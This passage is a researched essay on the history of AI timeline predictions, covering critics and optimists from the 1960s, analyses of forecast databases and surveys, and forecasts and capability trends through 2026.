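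In *AI prediction case study 2*, part of a paper for a 2012 conference, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh say they think Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons, but went too far. Dreyfus wrote that "the boundary may be near", and that nobody could then do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought researchers would in the long run have to consider machines that were not digital. Armstrong and his colleagues cite digital computers that play chess, translate and win quiz shows as evidence against this. Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more generously. He thinks Dreyfus usually used "digital computer" to mean a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. On that reading, the later success of neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, counts in Dreyfus's favour.

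One reader of the case study objected that Dreyfus said no to everything, so he was bound to be right in a period when little happened. This is a fair point about his record as a whole, but his 1965 report also named particular obstacles, such as ambiguity and context, that researchers did run into.

Even so, Armstrong and his colleagues think that people in 1965 had good reasons to find Dreyfus implausible, since he was an outsider with no training in the field who was contradicting its experts. Claude Shannon, by contrast, was an insider who had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop. At a panel in 1961 he said there was "very little similarity" between the way computers and brains worked. He suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of machine, in which no single component did anything easy to describe. He warned that such a machine might be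 very difficult to invent.

Two years later Shannon compared AI research to drilling for oil, with "many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling". He wrote that if machines were ever going to become smarter than people and take over, that was a long way off. But he expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years. He also thought forecasts were usually too conservative, because people assume linear progress when science grows exponentially. Someone in 1963 could easily have taken that as a reason to trust Simon's predictions.

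On the same 1961 panel, John McCarthy objected even more sharply to John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had asked Minsky how long he would have to wait. McCarthy said Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false" because it was static and based on the computers of the day. Pierce said he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy point by point. Computers did change enormously, as McCarthy said they would, but Pierce was right not to expect quick results.

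Muehlhauser tries to imagine what he would have concluded. He thinks he might well have believed the optimists if he had studied the question for fewer than fifteen hours and spent most of that time talking to them. After more than forty hours, he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he cannot read Dreyfus without hindsight. Anyone who looked for the doubts could have found them, but nobody in the early 1960s could have proved the optimists wrong.

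### Did researchers learn restraint?

On page 144, Crevier says that AI researchers seem to have learned from the experience "to guard against exaggerating the accuracy of their current theories". He adds that when the field revived in the 1980s, some older researchers warned younger colleagues about claiming too much.

There is good evidence for this in the case of human-level AI. A collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three published individual predictions of human-level AI, or something like it, between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. In 1984, Drew McDermott warned of an AI winter during a panel of senior researchers on "The Dark Ages of AI". The same year, *Fortune* reported that Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank thought expert systems relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques and had become practical only because computing was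 cheaper.

Veterans made some of the boldest claims about products. Feigenbaum, who co-founded three companies, maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a skilled professional. According to Haigh, DARPA promised Congress that its Strategic Computing Initiative would have direct military uses, assuming that existing methods needed only better hardware. DARPA gave up the initiative's flagship project, a self-driving vehicle, at the end of 1987. By 1989 the Digital Equipment Corporation, the industry's showcase, had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, which few other companies could afford.

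Some people noticed the resemblance to the 1950s while the boom was still growing. Joseph Weizenbaum, an AI researcher turned critic, reviewed Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book in 1983. In a passage that Garvey quotes, he remarked that, by the American leaders' own account, Japan's goals had nearly been achieved a quarter of a century earlier. Researchers had become more careful about predicting machines as intelligent as people, but not about predicting what they could sell in the next few years.

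Crevier made a dated prediction himself, forecasting that computers would have common sense by about 2020. The most ambitious attempt to give them common sense at the time was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat had begun in 1983 to supply a computer with an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge. Lenat estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but Haigh reports that Lenat's grand vision never materialised.

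Programs that could give sensible answers to most everyday questions arrived in the early 2020s, and they had learned from huge quantities of text. Crevier's date was within a few years of this, much closer than Simon's prediction about chess, though a single forecast can be right by luck.

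## How have later writers used these predictions, and are they good evidence?

Later writers mostly quote Simon and Minsky to warn about AI experts in general. The failed forecasts show that the most distinguished people in a field can be badly wrong about its future. They are much weaker evidence about how far to discount today's forecasts, because they come from a few people who knew one another and may not have shared their colleagues' views.

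Few writers set the warning out as an argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. In the 1950s and 1960s, leading experts forecast human-level AI within about a generation.
2. They were wrong.
3. Experts who forecast human-level AI today are in a similar position.
4. So their forecasts deserve a discount.

Muehlhauser began his study partly because Open Philanthropy had encountered this reasoning and wanted to know whether to adjust its views. Hardly anyone except Simon disputes that the founders got the dates wrong. People disagree about whether the founders represented expert opinion and whether today's experts resemble them.

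### Quotations without their context

Few of these writers rely on Crevier for the forecasts, though Muehlhauser does and gives page numbers. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, cite Crevier for his verdict on Dreyfus. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Simon and Minsky from their own books and does not cite Crevier. Quoting the books is sound for the wording, but readers who see only the quotations miss Crevier's reports that Minsky denied the *Life* forecast and that older researchers later became more careful.

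*Conclusion*, the last page of an undated overview of AI on Swarthmore College's website, for example, lists a forecast of a machine with "the general intelligence of a human being" in three to eight years and credits it to "Marvin Minsky, MIT, 1970". The page mentions neither the *Life* article nor Minsky's denial, and its quotation omits the word "average" before "human being". It uses this and three other quotations to support the claim that AI has exaggerated more than most fields. Simon's chess forecast, also on the list, would have supported that claim without the disputed one.

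### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to use data rather than anecdotes. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a Californian group concerned with advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. For a range he took the midpoint, so *Life*'s three to eight years would become 1975. For a collection of expert opinions he took the median, so a survey of dozens of people counted the same as one remark to a magazine.

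The most common forecast put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. I. J. Good's guesses fit this pattern. In 1962 he guessed 1978, which was 16 years away, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, which was 24 years away. A cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work look important, but far enough away that the forecaster will have retired before it can be proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a theory that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

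By 2012, fifteen of the forecasts had failed, and these clustered in much the same way as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala thought this suggested that newer forecasts had the same biases. But only forecasts with fairly short deadlines could have failed by then, so some of the resemblance was inevitable.

They also reported that experts' forecasts looked just like non-experts', and concluded that expertise added nothing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet. The database didn't record who was an expert, but it had a column for how each person had arrived at a date, which marked 62 forecasts "expert authority". That seems to have meant that the forecaster was either an expert relying on intuition or a non-expert relying on experts. An expert who gave an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and the futurist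 Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasts again by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers aiming at general AI | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
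| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups do look different. After the correction, forecasters still tend to say "about twenty years", and this tendency is strongest among people who work on human-level AI. The database cannot be used to determine whether experts forecast better than other people.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), still quotes the original finding without the correction Grace published ten years earlier. Language models drafted most of the report, and each of the human authors then checked every reference. Such a check can confirm that a quotation is accurate without showing that the people who wrote it have since abandoned the claim.

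### Did the founders speak for their field?

Muehlhauser examined an edited version of the same database, with 65 individual forecasts. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He puts the remainder at 29, which would make 75 in all. The right figure is probably 19, which gives 65 and agrees with his statement that the three named groups make up about 70% of the forecasts.

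Five forecasts are a small sample, and they were not independent, since Minsky and Simon's group knew each other's views. Muehlhauser also points out that most early AI publications do not discuss how soon human-level AI might arrive, and that sceptics may have had less reason than enthusiasts to write about it. Some who did were cautious. In 1960 Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He thought this left perhaps 15 years for people and computers to think in partnership, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

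The best evidence of what ordinary researchers believed is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50 years (figures are rounded). AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Donald Michie, the British AI researcher who reported the results, said very little about how the survey was done. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give percentages that add up to only 62, but these are probably numbers of people, which would give nearly the same split.

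The survey supports Muehlhauser's complaint that people exaggerate the early hype, since nearly three-quarters of the respondents did not expect human-level AI within Simon's twenty years. Armstrong and colleagues treat it as a hint that experts who publish forecasts may differ from the rest of their field. But the researchers of 1972 had already seen 16 years of disappointments, so their answers do not show what the field believed in 1960. They also did not turn out to be especially good forecasters. When Grace (2015) wrote *Michie and overoptimism*, almost three-quarters of them had not yet been proved wrong, but by 2022, when the 50-year predictions came due, about three in five had been too optimistic.

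Later researchers, too, sometimes gave answers other than twenty years. In 2006 the organisers of a conference marking the Dartmouth workshop's fiftieth anniversary asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results, in which 41% of 123 people said never, another 41% said in more than 50 years, and only 7% said within 25. If the shortest of today's forecasts are roughly right, most of that audience was far too pessimistic.

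Writers classify Claude Shannon differently depending on which of his remarks they quote. Muehlhauser presents him as the leading sceptic among the early insiders, based on what he said at a panel in 1961 and wrote in 1963. Mitchell puts him with the optimists, quoting another remark from 1961 in which he "confidently" expected something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years. That prediction is vaguer than Minsky's about general intelligence, and Shannon may have had a much simpler machine in mind, but it still makes him a less convincing sceptic than Muehlhauser suggests.

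### Are today's experts making the same mistakes?

Armstrong and colleagues read the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop as if they did not know what happened next, and judged it sensible. "Rarely have such plausible predictions turned out to be so wrong", they write. Their judgement makes it harder to defend today's experts by arguing that the founders were careless. The organisers had experience of building computers or programming languages, broke the problem into parts, and understood that a machine could not simply search through everything. Computers were already doing calculations that only very able people had managed, and nobody had reason to suspect that understanding English would be so much harder.

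They do find one assumption that people could have questioned at the time. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the day, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine was assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence. The proposal was also less rash than its reputation suggests, since it promised "a significant advance" on one or more problems in a summer, not human-level AI. But if careful experts could be so wrong, today's experts cannot rely on care and experience to prevent similar mistakes.

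Mitchell gives a more specific explanation, blaming four fallacies for the repeated overconfidence about AI. She begins with the companies and journalists who promised self-driving cars by 2020, then goes back to Simon and Minsky.

One mistake is the first-step fallacy, which *Fortune* had already described in 1982. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was progressing towards a Moon landing. People also assume that whatever is easy for humans must be easy for machines, though recognising a face has often proved harder to program than chess. They mislead themselves by describing programs in human terms. Drew McDermott complained in 1976 about programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND", and suggested that they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Finally,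 people assume that intelligence is all in the brain and that a machine could have it without anything like a body.

Several of these fallacies fit the founders well. Simon and Newell did extrapolate from logic and chess, and Bellman objected to their words "think", "learn" and "create" for much the same reason as McDermott. The fallacy about easy and hard tasks fits Simon less well. Mitchell quotes him as saying that nothing of interest in cognition happens in less than a tenth of a second, roughly the time it takes to recognise one's mother. Yet in 1960 he expected eyes, hands and legs to be harder to replace than office work.

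Some of Mitchell's examples look weaker now than they did in 2021. She listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest things for machines, and one of her examples of the first-step fallacy was the description of GPT-3, an early language model, as a "step toward general intelligence". Within two years GPT-3's successors could converse about almost anything, and by 2026 language models, which have no bodies, were writing software and proving theorems. Mitchell was right that success at one task does not guarantee success at others, so GPT-3's abilities alone did not justify its admirers' claim, but it now looks very much like the step they said it was.

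Armstrong and Sotala distinguish goals that need only "grind", a large but predictable amount of work, from goals that need insight, which nobody can schedule. They point out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. If human-level AI depends on insight, it could come earlier or later than expected. That is a reason to be less sure of any date, as Armstrong and Sotala recommended, but not a reason to assume that AI will be late.

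### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did a few years ago. According to Sarma and colleagues, a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey the year before. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical estimate for a less demanding kind of general AI fell from 50 years away in 2020 to under ten by 2025. Sarma and colleagues point out that 2047 was still about two decades off, so the survey may only continue the old pattern of predicting such machines in about 20 years.

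Some forecasters have broken the pattern by predicting dates they can expect to reach before they retire, though their forecasts may have other faults. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI systems begin to improve themselves, moved his estimate for general AI from about 2027 to about 2030. The new date was still only about five years away. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that some leaders of the top AI laboratories expected general AI within one to four years.

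Other writers think the economy will change slowly even if the machines improve quickly. Sarma and colleagues cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), among other works, for the point that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform society. Electricity, for example, brought no measurable gains in productivity for decades. AI's abilities have also been uneven. In an experiment published in 2023, consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. The researchers called this a "jagged technological frontier".

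Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes about AI's future are more about history and how technology develops than about the machines. Someone who thinks AI moves in cycles will see the founders' failed predictions as the start of another cycle, while someone who believes progress is steadily accelerating will think the founders were right about the direction and wrong about the date. But both sides now have much more evidence than they had in 1960.

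When Simon spoke in 1957, he could point to a handful of programs, including one that could tell an O from an A. Researchers now measure what AI can do. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. Sarma and colleagues report that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching nearly five hours for the best system METR had tested by the end of 2025. A year later, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI for purposes its makers did not choose, whereas Winograd could script SHRDLU's best-known conversation in advance.

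Forecasters also have good records of how fast the inputs are growing. The computing power used to train the leading models has been increasing four- to fivefold a year. But trend data alone do not make a forecast reliable. Fisher and Severini recall that the American historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and concluded in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

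In other ways forecasters are still in the same position as Simon and Minsky. Armstrong and Sotala considered feedback one of the most important conditions for good expert judgement. Forecasters now get plenty of it on short-term questions, but human-level AI has not yet arrived, so nobody knows whose method for predicting it works. The founders would also have recognized the jagged frontier of AI abilities, since their programs proved theorems long before any program could hold an ordinary conversation.

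Test scores can mislead too. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. But when researchers hid one of the possible answers to each question, GPT-4 supplied it 57% of the time, which suggests that the test may have been in its training data.

Outsiders who want to know how much AI contributes to AI research still depend heavily on companies with an interest in the answer. Sarma and colleagues note that the most informative records belong to the laboratories and are private. People's impressions are a poor substitute. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the 19% is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is a good reason to ask for measurements.
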